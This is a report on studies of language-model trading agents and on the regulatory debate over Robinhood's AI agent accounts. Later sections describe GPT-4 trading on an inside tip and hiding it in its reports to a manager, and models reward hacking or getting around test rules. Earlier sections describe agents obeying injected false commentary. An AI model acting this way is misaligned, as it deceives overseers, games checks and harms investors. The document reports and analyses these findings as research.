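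Evidence from financial markets is thinner. Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, a former chair of the SEC, said high-frequency trading machines were already cooperating without human input, but his remark is not a measurement of cooperation. They also cite research that found AI-driven strategies profit mainly from retail investors who trade on price patterns. The same investors lose in the simulation, but programs that compete instead of colluding could also profit from them.

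Germany could help settle the question if its labels for algorithmic orders also recorded whether the algorithm learns from its results. Regulators could then check whether learning programs trade more cautiously when they trade with each other, and whether they become aggressive after one of them breaks the pattern.

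## Language models as traders in simulated markets

The Q-learning programs that learned to collude needed millions of practice trades, but a language model can trade as soon as it is instructed to, because it has already learned from a vast amount of text, some of it about investing. That training may also have given it habits that nobody chose with trading in mind. If thousands of customers use agents built on a few such models, other investors have reason to care whether the agents trade alike and whether they obey the law. Researchers have studied both questions, mostly in simulated markets.

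### A herding experiment with professionals and models

Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, reran a standard laboratory test for herding by copying, with language models as the participants. Their paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, compares the models' decisions with those of 32 finance professionals in London who took part in the original experiment, published in 2009.

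In each round, a share is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each of eight traders receives a private signal, either white or blue. White suggests the share is worth 100, blue suggests 0, and the signal is right 70% of the time. Each trader decides what to do for each colour. A computer then picks one trader, who buys, sells or does nothing. The others see the trade but not the signal behind it, and a market maker adjusts the price. The round ends when all eight have had a turn.

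In one version, the market maker knows that every trader has a signal. If the first trader buys at 50, the price rises to 70, because the buyer probably saw white. If the second trader then sees blue, the two signals cancel out, so the share is worth 50 to that trader, who should sell at 70. Copying earlier trades is never profitable in this version, because the price already reflects everything they revealed.

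In the other version, the market maker believes there is only a 15% chance that anyone has information, so it moves the price slowly, and copying can be profitable.

| Decision | Professionals, copying never pays | Models, copying never pays | Professionals, copying can pay | Models, copying can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows own signal, whatever its colour | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follows one colour, does nothing on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
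| Makes the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Does nothing whatever the signal | 12% | 0.1% | 17% | 0% |
| Trades against own signal | 3% | 0% | under 1% | 0% |

The figures for models are averages across Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. In these tests, when the models ignored their signals and traded, they always traded against the majority.

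The models differed widely around these averages. Where copying is never profitable, Llama 3 followed its signal, whatever the colour, in 98% of decisions, but Claude 3.5 did so in only 37%. In many of the other cases, Claude 3.5 followed signals of one colour and did nothing on signals of the other.

### Why the models did not copy

Hansen and Lee call following one's own signal "rational", but it isn't always the most profitable choice. In the settings where copying other traders can be profitable, it was the better choice in more than a third of the models' decisions, but the models never copied in those cases.

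In slides from November 2025, Hansen and Lee give an example. Six traders had taken their turns, with four buying, one selling and one doing nothing, and the price stood at about 62. A trader who knows that signals exist can work out the odds that the share is worth 100. Allowing for a few traders who act at random, each purchase multiplies those odds by about 2.26 and each sale divides them by the same amount. Four purchases and one sale therefore give:

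2.26³ ≈ 11.5 to 1

A blue signal multiplies the odds by 3/7, which leaves about 4.9 to 1, or an 83% chance that the share is worth 100. The share is worth about 83 on average, so the trader should buy at 62 even with a blue signal. Claude 3.7 used only its own signal, valued the share at 30 and chose to sell. At that valuation, selling at 62 would gain about 32, but the sale would lose about 21 on average.

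In almost two-thirds of their written explanations, the models valued the share from the private signal alone, which suggests that this mistake was common. So the models avoided herding partly because they overlooked useful information, which is less reassuring than if they had weighed the crowd's trades and rejected them.

A firm trading with such a model would probably try to correct the mistake. When Hansen and Lee told the models when copying would be profitable, the models copied in 47% of decisions, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to about 15 in the experiment's currency. They still missed many profitable chances to copy, but the result shows that an instruction meant to raise profits can also produce herding.

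Reversing the usual colours also had a large effect. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models behaved much as before. When the researchers swapped the colours, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, and Llama 3 sometimes copied the crowd. The swapped colours are realistic, because Chinese trading screens commonly show rising prices in red. Claude 3.7 behaved much the same whatever the colours, so newer models may be less prone to this error.

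The models traded in much the same way whether the experiment's currency was worthless or each unit was worth £1 million. Telling them to act like people driven partly by greed and fear didn't make them herd either.

### Markets without human-sized bubbles

Traders who copy one another can push a price far above what an asset is worth. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used a different classic experiment, in which human traders reliably create such bubbles.

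Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash, and can trade for 30 periods. A share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 each period, with equal probability, so it earns 0.7 on average. Cash earns 5% interest each period, so 14 in cash also earns 0.7. At the end, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. A share is therefore worth 14 throughout, and every trader has the information needed to work this out.

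Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each, and compared them with 19 markets of people. The average human price was typically about 21 units away from 14, compared with less than 1 unit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Other models did worse. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 traded, prices rose steadily and did not crash. xAI's Grok-2 and Mistral Large produced bubbles that burst, though these were much smaller than the human ones. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the price was well below 14 before it recovered. Three further markets mixed all six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, but the third had a noticeable bubble.

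Model traders therefore do not reproduce human bubbles, at least in size, but some can still create their own. Henning and colleagues also found that the models' strategies varied less than people's. This did little harm when the models valued the share correctly, but it would be a problem if they all made the same mistake.

### Correlated decisions and the risk floor

The most direct study of whether models react alike is *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), by Ross, So and colleagues at MIT and Harvard. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between the share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the price's volatility and analysts' opinions.

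If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, a good trader buys because of the $20 gap. Ross and colleagues estimated how strongly each model reacted to such gaps and subtracted that reaction from its trades. The remainder reflects everything else that affected the model, such as the trend or the analysts' views. They then compared each pair of models to measure how closely their remainders matched.

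More capable models had more similar remainders. The study measured capability with general tests, such as exam questions and people's votes on chatbot answers, rather than tests of trading skill. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference to this similarity.

The similarity limits how much safety comes from having many different agents. Suppose each agent's remainder has a part that all agents share and a part of its own. Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. Ross and colleagues found a variance of 0.021 for a single model's remainder, of which 0.010 was shared, leaving 0.011 for the agent's own part.

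Now take the average remainder of N agents. The shared part is the same for all of them, so averaging does not reduce it. The agents' own parts are independent and tend to cancel out. Their sum has a variance of N × 0.011, and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves 0.011/N. The total is:

0.010 + 0.011/N

| Number of agents | Variance of the average remainder | Variance if the agents were fully independent |
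|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.00002 |

The variance never falls below 0.010, however many agents there are. Ross and colleagues call this the risk floor. If σ² is the variance for one agent and ρ is the average correlation between two agents, the floor is ρσ². Here σ² is 0.021, so ρ is 0.010/0.021, or about 0.48. Because the floor is about half the variance for one agent, even a very large group of these agents is only about as steady as two independent ones.

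*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study that found even stronger correlation among language models that made forecasts for a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Ten of these forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

The title of Ross and colleagues' paper goes further than this evidence supports. A better model may resemble others more closely but also have a smaller remainder. If the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.70 while one model's variance fell from 0.021 to 0.012, the floor would drop from 0.010 to 0.0084. A higher correlation alone therefore doesn't prove that better models are riskier.

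The remaining similarity can be reasonable. If the analysts' views contain useful information, good traders should all respond to them, and their trades will look alike. The sample is also small. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent. With so few models, it is hard to rule out the effect of sharing a supplier that Gong's model predicts.

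### Accurate information and false commentary

Similar trades can harm a market unless they push the price towards the true value. Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market for one share, whose value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language-model agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, and received a roughly accurate estimate of the share's value.

The more agents in the market, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With only agents trading, the usual error after the price settled was about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests, but it traded most cautiously when the price was wrong, so it corrected errors more slowly. Random traders are easy to beat, and the agents did not have to find out the share's value themselves.

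The researchers then added eight pieces of market commentary to every round. When the commentary was mixed and general, the agents still kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. In another test, all eight pieces falsely said the estimate was 25 to 30% too high and told the agents to use a lower value. With only agents in the market, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the error with only random traders.

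Suppose the share's value jumps from 100 to 120 while the price is still 100. An agent that believes 120 is 25% too high values the share at 96, so it sells when it should buy. Every other agent has read the same commentary and makes the same mistake. All the agents' trades pushed the price in the right direction when the commentary was mixed, but only 42% of Sonnet's and 54% of Haiku's did when it was false.

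Because the commentary also included instructions, the test does not show how easily false news alone misleads the models. Language models are trained to follow instructions, and Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, found that models in another simulated market did so even when it lost them money. Ross and colleagues also did not test people with the same commentary, so their study can't show whether professionals would have done better.

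Agents can also make a fall in prices worse without any false news. Wang and Saxena measured how three recent models traded, then simulated hundreds of agents that behaved the same way. With 400 agents that sold when prices fell, a crash similar in size to the one in 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. The agents all sold in response to the same fall, as portfolio insurance programs did in 1987.

### How the findings fit together

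The agents in the two experiments had different information, which can explain the apparent conflict between Hansen and Lee's result and Ross and colleagues'. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a private signal. Agents that followed their signals traded differently from one another, because some saw white and others saw blue. Ross and colleagues gave all the agents the same news, so those that relied on it traded alike.

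Suppose 1,000 agents each receive a separate report that is right 70% of the time. About 700 trade in the right direction and 300 in the wrong one, so the majority is almost certain to be right. If they all read the same report, all 1,000 trade in the same direction. When that report is wrong, as it is 30% of the time, none of them trades against the mistake.

The same reasoning explains Henning and colleagues' results. Every trader in that experiment had complete and accurate information about the share, so models that calculated correctly agreed on a price of about 14. Their agreement was harmless because both the information and the calculation were correct.

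Customers' agents will probably be closer to the agents in Ross and colleagues' market than to Hansen and Lee's traders, because most will read the same company filings and news, and few ordinary customers have private information about a company. But customers have different goals, savings and attitudes to risk. Lopez-Lira found that models could act as bargain hunters, trend followers or market makers if told to, and that the mix of these types affected whether bubbles formed. If customers give their agents varied instructions, the agents may trade less alike than the experiments suggest, though there will be less variety if most customers ask for the highest profit.

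### What simulated markets leave out

Real markets have other traders who can profit from the agents' mistakes. If agents sold shares worth $120 for $96, a fund that did not believe the false commentary could buy them, pushing the price back up. In Ross and colleagues' worst case, every trader used the same model and read the same commentary, so there was no such buyer. The errors were smaller when agents made up less of the market.

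Simulated agents also trade only one asset, usually under a fixed rule for how orders move the price. Real agents could spread a mistake from one share to another or move their money somewhere safer. The studies ran few trials, often only three for each set of conditions.

The herding and bubble experiments have been in the academic literature for years, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. A model that recognised the bubble experiment could use those descriptions to arrive at the right price of 14, but it would have no such help in pricing a new company whose value nobody knew.

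Hansen and Lee warn that results from current models may not predict how future ones behave. That warning already applies to their study and to Henning and colleagues', since newer models have replaced all the ones tested in both.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, is building a simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will compare asset managers that use language models with ones that follow written rules. It will study how the model-based managers interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to limits over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

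Project Logos could fill some of the gaps, because the earlier experiments mostly asked models to trade a single asset. It would be especially useful if the researchers varied how much information the managers shared while keeping the models the same. In June 2026, BIS described the project as ongoing and reported no results.

### GPT-4 and the inside tip

In 2023, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, ran the best-known test of whether a language model would break the law while trading. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the job of trading shares for an invented company, with all trades and messages simulated. The company was doing badly, and a manager pressed GPT-4 for better results. A colleague then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger.

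Trading on such a tip is illegal, and GPT-4 had information that the company's management disapproved of it. Although nobody had told it to break the rules or lie, it still bought the shares in most runs. When it reported to the manager, it usually hid the tip and gave another reason for the purchase, such as market trends.

The researchers could detect the deception because GPT-4 also wrote its reasoning in notes that the manager did not see. A supervisor who read only its reports would have seen an ordinary explanation for a profitable trade.

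The test shows that a model can break a rule it knows about and then hide the violation. It does not measure how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenario to combine pressure with temptation. GPT-4 is also an old model now. But a real trading agent may face similar conditions, since its owner wants profits and some of the text it reads could contain inside information.

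### Newer models and trading rules

Researchers have more recently tested for less deliberate breaches. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in 1,680 simulated sessions. In each 12-minute session, the models made a decision every minute. They had to buy a fixed amount at a low cost in some sessions and acted as market makers in others.

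Neither model set off a misconduct alert when buying. Sonnet bought nearly all of its order, but Haiku bought only about 60%, so an agent can obey the rules and still do the job badly.

When acting as market makers, the models sometimes traded with themselves. If an agent is offering to sell at $20.01 and then sends an order to buy at that price, it may buy its own shares. Such trades can mislead other investors about how much real trading is happening, and regulators can treat them as misconduct if they are deliberate. Without pre-trade limits, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions and Haiku in 2 of 120, though nothing suggests that either model meant to deceive anyone.

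Adding a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct reduced Sonnet's figure to 2 of 30. A pre-trade limit blocking any order that would trade with the agent's own offers reduced it to zero. The whole set of limits also reduced Sonnet's trading as a market maker by about 15%, but most of the blocked orders broke a different limit, on how many prices the agent could quote at once. A narrower check might therefore have prevented the self-trades with less loss of trading.

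With the reminder, Haiku unexpectedly broke the required reply format more often. When a reply broke the format, the trading software could not use it and did nothing for that turn. This happened in 4 of Haiku's 360 sessions as a market maker without the reminder, and in 45 with it. Haiku also traded less, with no clear reduction in self-trades. An instruction that makes one model safer can make another less reliable, so a broker would need to test each change on each model.

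In a separate test, the researchers asked Sonnet 240 times to design manipulative trading. It refused every time and offered to help detect manipulation instead. That is encouraging, but the request was openly improper and always worded the same way. The 2023 test was harder in this respect, because GPT-4 was doing a legitimate job when it came across a chance to break the law. Nandi and colleagues' buying and market-making tasks did not include inside information or pressure from a manager, so they can't show whether newer models would break the law in that situation.

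Wang and Saxena also tested how three recent models responded to false news, and all three sold their entire holding after reading one headline. Loss limits and automatic halts outside the model prevented the crashes that such sales caused in their simulation. However, none of the 15 academic designs they reviewed described a way to stop trading without waiting for the model to respond, and the seven with published code enforced no loss or position limits outside the model.

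### How often models cheat at other work

Tests outside trading give a broader picture of whether models can be trusted when nobody is checking closely. They often measure reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task properly. A trading agent told to keep reported losses below 5% might do something similar by listing a falling share at an old price in its report instead of selling it.

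In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for many models, tested in 25 scenarios, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

A customer who picks an agent without knowing which model it uses could therefore get one that cheats almost 80 times as often as another. Even the lowest rate could matter if many people use the same model. If 10,000 agents each had one chance to cheat in a day, a rate of 0.8% would mean 80 cases, and 62.8% would mean 6,280. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that agents get such chances many times a day and that the rate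 should be very close to zero.

These figures don't measure how often an agent would break trading laws. Gray Swan created situations in which cheating was possible, and a model might be more or less careful with real money. The company argues that cheating when little is at stake is a sign of larger problems when the stakes are higher. That is plausible, because a model may learn during training that passing a check is enough, but someone would have to test the claim on trading tasks to know.

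A model that does well on one test may do badly on another. Gray Swan also measured how often an attacker's hidden instructions changed a model's behaviour. The rate ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an Nvidia model. A broker that wants a trustworthy agent would need to test it for both honesty and resistance to manipulation.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has also found cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the tests involved cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, and all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get around the rules.

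Telling a model not to cheat is only partly effective. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, a US research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, reports that models sometimes cheat even while mentioning the instruction not to. It also cites research in which models gave an explicit justification in their written reasoning in 72% of cheating cases. A broker that kept and searched its agents' reasoning might therefore catch many breaches missing from their reports, but it would need order records to find the rest.

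## Robinhood's accounts for AI agents and the dispute over new rules

Most tests of language models as traders have used pretend money. Since 27 May 2026, customers of the US broker Robinhood have been able to let an AI agent trade with their real money. Eight members of Congress have asked the SEC what protects these customers and the rest of the market. Robinhood argues that agents give ordinary investors tools that only professionals used to have. The dispute is partly about who pays when an agent makes a mistake and whether limits on single accounts are enough once many people use similar agents.

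### How the accounts work

At first, customers had to supply their own agent. They connected a model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents use outside services. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can then see all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including balances, holdings and past orders. It can trade in only one of them, which the customer opens and funds for this purpose.

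Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the agent's tools, including ones for looking up prices, previewing an order to see any warnings, placing it and cancelling it. In the first version, an agent could buy shares and sell those the account already held, but could not bet on a fall in price. Options and cryptocurrency were to follow, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. Customers get a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time.

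On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its app. The customer names an agent, picks a model, opens a separate account and gives instructions in plain words. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration that offered two models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which will let the agent carry out an instruction repeatedly, for example every morning or throughout the night.

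A built-in agent asks the customer to approve each trade unless the customer turns this setting off. In May, Robinhood (2026) had described manual approval as opt-in, so the new default is stricter. But a Loop that trades while its owner sleeps is of little use if every trade has to wait for approval, so the customers who rely most on their agents have the most reason to turn the setting off.

Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* for employees who tested the built-in agent before its release, disabling the agent prevents new instructions but does not cancel orders that Robinhood has already received. A kill switch at a trading firm would cancel those orders too. Robinhood's public terms may differ from the employee terms.

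### Early figures on use and performance

By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Roberts calls these uses transactions, but they include looking up share prices, so the number of trades is probably far smaller.

On 27 October, Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that the agent accounts held more than $250 million, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the call. With 150,000 accounts, the average would be about $1,700, or less if more customers had joined by then. Robinhood's monthly figures (Robinhood, 2026) show that all its customers had $383 billion on the platform at the end of October, so agent accounts held about $1 in every $1,500.

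No public figures appear to show whether these accounts do better or worse than people who trade for themselves. Even a full year of results would be hard to interpret, because agents that choose similar shares tend to be lucky or unlucky together. Suppose the yearly return on a single account typically differs from the market's by 20 percentage points, and the correlation between any two accounts is 0.1. By the same reasoning as Ross and colleagues' risk floor, the average of a very large number of accounts would still typically differ from the market by:

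20 × √0.1 ≈ 6 percentage points

Agents as a group could beat the market by six points in one year through luck alone. The customers who open these accounts probably also differ from those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups would not show what the agents contributed.

Robinhood offers agents extra data from other companies, mostly for $10 a month after a free trial. That is $120 a year, or about 7% of an account worth $1,700, so the data would have to raise the account's annual return by about seven percentage points to pay for itself. The most expensive service at launch, at $30 a month, would cost about 21% of the account each year. The subscriptions are optional, and a customer with $100,000 would hardly notice the cost, but they are a poor deal for an account of average size.

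### A misread instruction

One of Robinhood's sample instructions tells an agent to buy $100 of a stock whenever its price falls by 2% or more in a day. Most people would take this to mean one purchase per day. But an agent that checks the price every minute might buy at every check while the price is down by that much. The employee test version allowed automated tasks to run every minute.

Suppose the customer has put $5,000 in the account and turned approvals off. At 10:00 the share is down 2%, and it stays there. The agent buys $100 worth every minute, and by 10:49 it has spent the whole $5,000 on 50 purchases. That evening the company reports bad results, and the share opens 20% lower the next day. The single $100 purchase the customer expected would have lost $20. The 50 purchases have lost $1,000, so the misreading cost the customer $980.

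Knight Capital's old code failed in a similar way in 2012. A limit of two purchases a day would have cut the loss here to $40. The EU requires trading firms to have this kind of limit on repeated trades.

The separate account limited the damage because the agent could not use the customer's other savings. Fifty notifications in 50 minutes would also have warned a customer who happened to look at their phone.

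### Who should pay for the mistake

Robinhood leaves this loss with the customer. A notice on its product page for agents, *Put institutional power to work*, states that customers assume all risk for the orders their agents place and that the company does not supervise, monitor or audit third-party agents. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that the terms treat the agent's investment decisions as the customer's own. According to the comparison site Finder, every provider of agentic trading leaves losses with the customer.

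There is a good reason to leave the loss with the customer. The customer chose the instruction, the amount in the account and whether to approve trades. Customers who could claim back any loss would have less reason to be careful, and some would blame the agent for their own bad bets. But customers can't inspect the model, and in this case the customer used the broker's own example.

The broker can often prevent such errors more easily than its customers can. If one account in 1,000 suffered an error like this each year, 150,000 accounts would have 150 errors and lose $147,000. Each customer's expected loss would be only about $1 a year, too little to make most people study how agents interpret instructions. Robinhood could avoid most of these losses by having the customer confirm before an agent repeats a purchase. But under its terms it doesn't have to pay for the errors, so its main reason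 to add this check is its reputation.

Robinhood also has much of the evidence needed to settle a dispute. In its May announcement, Robinhood said that its support staff can compare the customer's instructions to an agent with what the agent did. That would reveal the 50 purchases, but it would not always reveal what the customer meant, since a few people might want to buy every minute.

The model's developer could correct a misreading for the customers of every broker. But the developer of a general-purpose model did not choose the schedule or the trading tools, and may know nothing about the customer's savings. The model may also have read the instruction sensibly at each check but had no record of its earlier purchases. In that case the fault lies in the system that ran it 50 times. Robinhood would have built that system if the customer was using a built-in agent.

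It is unclear whom the law would hold liable. According to Roberts, Robinhood says that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that acting on an agent's suggestion is like acting on one from a friend or the internet. The comparison fits outside agents better than built-in ones, because Robinhood selects the built-in agents' models and supplies their tools and data. Agents can also place orders themselves, which a friend who makes a suggestion usually doesn't do.

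A fair rule would probably treat bad bets and faulty trades differently. If the agent buys once, as instructed, and the share falls, the customer should bear the loss. If its orders clearly depart from the recorded instruction, the broker could refund the difference, which is $980 here. The broker could then recover the money from the developer if the model was at fault. This would give the broker a financial reason to add checks. The rule would be hard to apply to vague instructions. Another of Robinhood's sample instructions asks for a portfolio of little-known companies that supply the AI industry, and nobody could say exactly which purchases would have been correct.

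### The case for restriction

On 23 June 2026, eight House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman wrote to SEC chair Paul Atkins about trading by AI agents (Office of Rep. Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026). Their letter contains 13 questions (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026).

Several questions are about what the SEC did before the launch, including whether it gave brokers approval or guidance and whether it asked for safeguards like funding limits, order-size limits or trade approval. The members also ask whether a broker's usual duties change when a customer uses an outside agent, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They ask whether the SEC has studied the risks of herding and of agents acting on false information or hidden instructions. The last question is whether the SEC has enough power to deal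 with these issues or needs a new law.

The letter's strongest argument is about responsibility. A person paid to choose investments for the public normally has to register, keep records and act in the client's interest. An AI agent may make the same choices, but the broker disclaims supervision of it and the developer mostly operates outside securities law. Customers could therefore lose these protections without anyone having decided to remove them.

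FINRA listed AI agents as a new area of risk in its 2026 oversight report. According to The Decoder's summary, FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, make decisions that are hard to follow, or leak sensitive data. General-purpose agents may lack the knowledge that financial tasks require, and a badly chosen goal could lead an agent to harm investors or markets. FINRA advises brokers to track what agents do and decide where a person needs to oversee them. The $5,000 example shows an agent going beyond what its user intended. But FINRA wrote the report before Robinhood's launch, so the report does not assess how well this product's controls address the risks.

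A week after the House letter, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England spoke about the wider market at a European Central Bank forum in Sintra. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) warned that agents that respond in the same way to the same triggers could make prices more volatile in a crisis, especially if they drift from their original goals. In her view, regulators now have to ask both whether each firm uses its models well and whether the financial system can observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour.

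Breeden raised the possibility of a safeguard, like a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also asked whether designers could build public goals, as well as private ones, into agents. She did not propose a rule, but offered both ideas as questions to explore, partly through simulations that the Bank is developing with other central banks. She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but she worried about how quickly that could change.

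### The SEC's response so far

The members of Congress asked the SEC for written answers by 31 July. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply as of 13 August. None seems to have appeared by early December either, though the SEC may have answered privately.

The SEC's public statements on AI since then have dealt with related subjects. Jarvis (2026) reported in *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance* that on 19 October the head of the agency's Investment Management Division told advisers not to wait for regulators to guide their use of AI, because guidance might come "too limited and too late". The SEC (2026) also announced a roundtable for 9 November on machine-readable data and AI, which the agency now calls "Super Intelligence".

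The SEC's examination priorities for 2027, published on 23 October, come closest to the issues in the letter. According to The National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026), examiners will check whether firms describe their use of AI accurately and whether algorithms give recommendations that suit each investor. These checks could matter for Robinhood's built-in agents if the SEC decides that an agent's suggestions are the broker's recommendations. They matter less for an agent that the customer brings from elsewhere.

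### The case against new rules

Robinhood's main argument is about access. Tenev presents the new products as tools that only hedge funds, big banks and quantitative trading firms once had. Some uses have a clear benefit. An agent could keep a portfolio at 20% in one share and 80% in another, as in one of Robinhood's samples, or buy a little every month. Many people neglect these chores, and an agent can help with them without having to outsmart other traders. Even the House letter accepts that agents could help investors make faster and better-informed decisions.

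Supporters of restriction can answer that hedge funds also employ people to test and watch their programs. Robinhood's defenders might reply that a separate account and trade approvals are a simple substitute. That reply is reasonable for obvious errors, such as buying 50 times, but weaker for a bad strategy, because a customer who can't judge the strategy can't usefully approve its trades either.

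Opponents of new rules also point out that existing rules, such as the Market Access Rule and the ban on manipulation, already cover orders from agents. A new rule would have to define AI agents, which may be difficult.

They can cite a rule the SEC proposed in 2023, which would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the technology they use to predict or guide investors' behaviour. Critics objected that the definition of this technology was so broad it could cover a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, and the House letter urges the agency to return to the issues.

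Built-in agents could create a conflict of interest, because Robinhood earns revenue when customers trade and also designs the tools the agents use to trade. It could unintentionally encourage unnecessary trading, though no evidence shows that it has. The 2023 proposal might have required Robinhood to look for this effect, but it would have done little about misread instructions or many agents selling at once.

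Existing duties may still leave customers exposed, because the Market Access Rule mainly protects brokers. The SEC's best-interest rule applies when a broker recommends an investment to a retail customer, which Robinhood says it isn't doing. The SEC could settle that point without a new rule by publishing its view of when an agent's suggestion counts as the broker's recommendation. This would give customers and brokers a clearer answer and avoid the problem of defining AI.

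The small sums involved are a stronger argument for waiting. If every agent account had sold all its holdings on one day in October, the sales would have totaled about $250 million, or 1.7% of the $14.8 billion of shares that Robinhood's customers traded on an average day that month. Portfolio insurance covered at least $60 billion of shares in 1987, or 240 times as much, in a far smaller market. On these figures, AI agents at Robinhood could not cause a crash like the one in 1987, and regulators have time to learn from how people use them.

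But Tenev told investors that use of the accounts was speeding up, and rules take time. India's rules for retail algorithms, for example, were due to apply in full about 14 months after publication. A small total can also be large relative to trading in one company's shares. Suppose agents that look for little-known AI suppliers put 2% of their $250 million, or $5 million, into the same share. If only $2 million of that share changes hands on a normal day, they could not all sell within a day without pushing the price down sharply. The fall would hurt shareholders who had never used an agent, though it would not threaten the financial system.

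### Approving every trade

Breeden doubts that regulators can realistically rely on a person to approve every action an agent takes. She was speaking about finance as a whole, including agents that might make thousands of decisions. But a saver whose agent trades three times a month can easily approve each trade. Approval would also work well in the $5,000 example, because a second request one minute after the first would show the customer that something was wrong.

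Reviewing an agent's orders gets harder as the number of trades grows. If the owner spent half a minute on each order, reviewing 40 orders a day would take 20 minutes. Many people would start to approve orders without reading them, and even the professional trader at Citigroup overrode 711 warnings at once.

A broker could require customers to approve every order, with no way to turn this off. That would prevent some costly mistakes, but it would also rule out overnight trading and most strategies that need a quick response. In the EU, a firm would still be subject to the rules on algorithmic trading if the program chose the order's price.

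A spending threshold would keep more of the benefit. The agent could trade alone up to, say, $200 a day and would need approval above that. In the example, it would stop for approval after two purchases. The customer would see one unusual request instead of a stream of routine ones, and would be more likely to read it.

Approval can also protect other investors, because it slows agents down. Suppose a false headline leads 100,000 agents to recommend selling the same share. Without approvals, their orders could all arrive within a minute or two. If customers had to approve the orders, some would respond at once and others hours later, and a few might check the headline and refuse. But the customer who sells first gets the best price, so each has a reason to turn approvals off even if everyone would be better off with them on. That is an argument for having a regulator set the default or the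 threshold, rather than brokers and their customers. When the news is true, however, customers who are slow to respond would sell at lower prices.

### What the account limits protect

| Danger | Effect of the separate account | Effect of approving each trade |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads an instruction | Limits the loss to the money in the account | Stops the errors that the customer notices |
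| A strategy that looks sensible loses money | Limits the loss to the money in the account | Helps little, since the customer may agree with each trade |
| The agent leaks account details | None, because the agent can read all the customer's accounts | None, because a leak needs no trade |
| Many agents sell the same share | Limits each customer's loss but not the total sold | Slows the selling and may prevent some of it |

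The limit on losses is firm only if the account cannot borrow. The employee terms allowed for margin accounts, in which customers trade partly with money borrowed from the broker. A customer who deposits $5,000, borrows another $5,000 and buys shares that fall by 60% has shares worth $4,000 and a debt of $5,000, so the customer has lost the whole deposit and still owes $1,000. Robinhood's product page also warns that some options strategies can lose more than the customer put in. A simple safeguard would bar agents from borrowing, and from using options strategies that carry this risk, unless the customer has specifically allowed it.

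The limit does even less to protect the market. If N customers each hold W in agent accounts, and their agents sell a fraction s of it, the total sold is:

N × W × s

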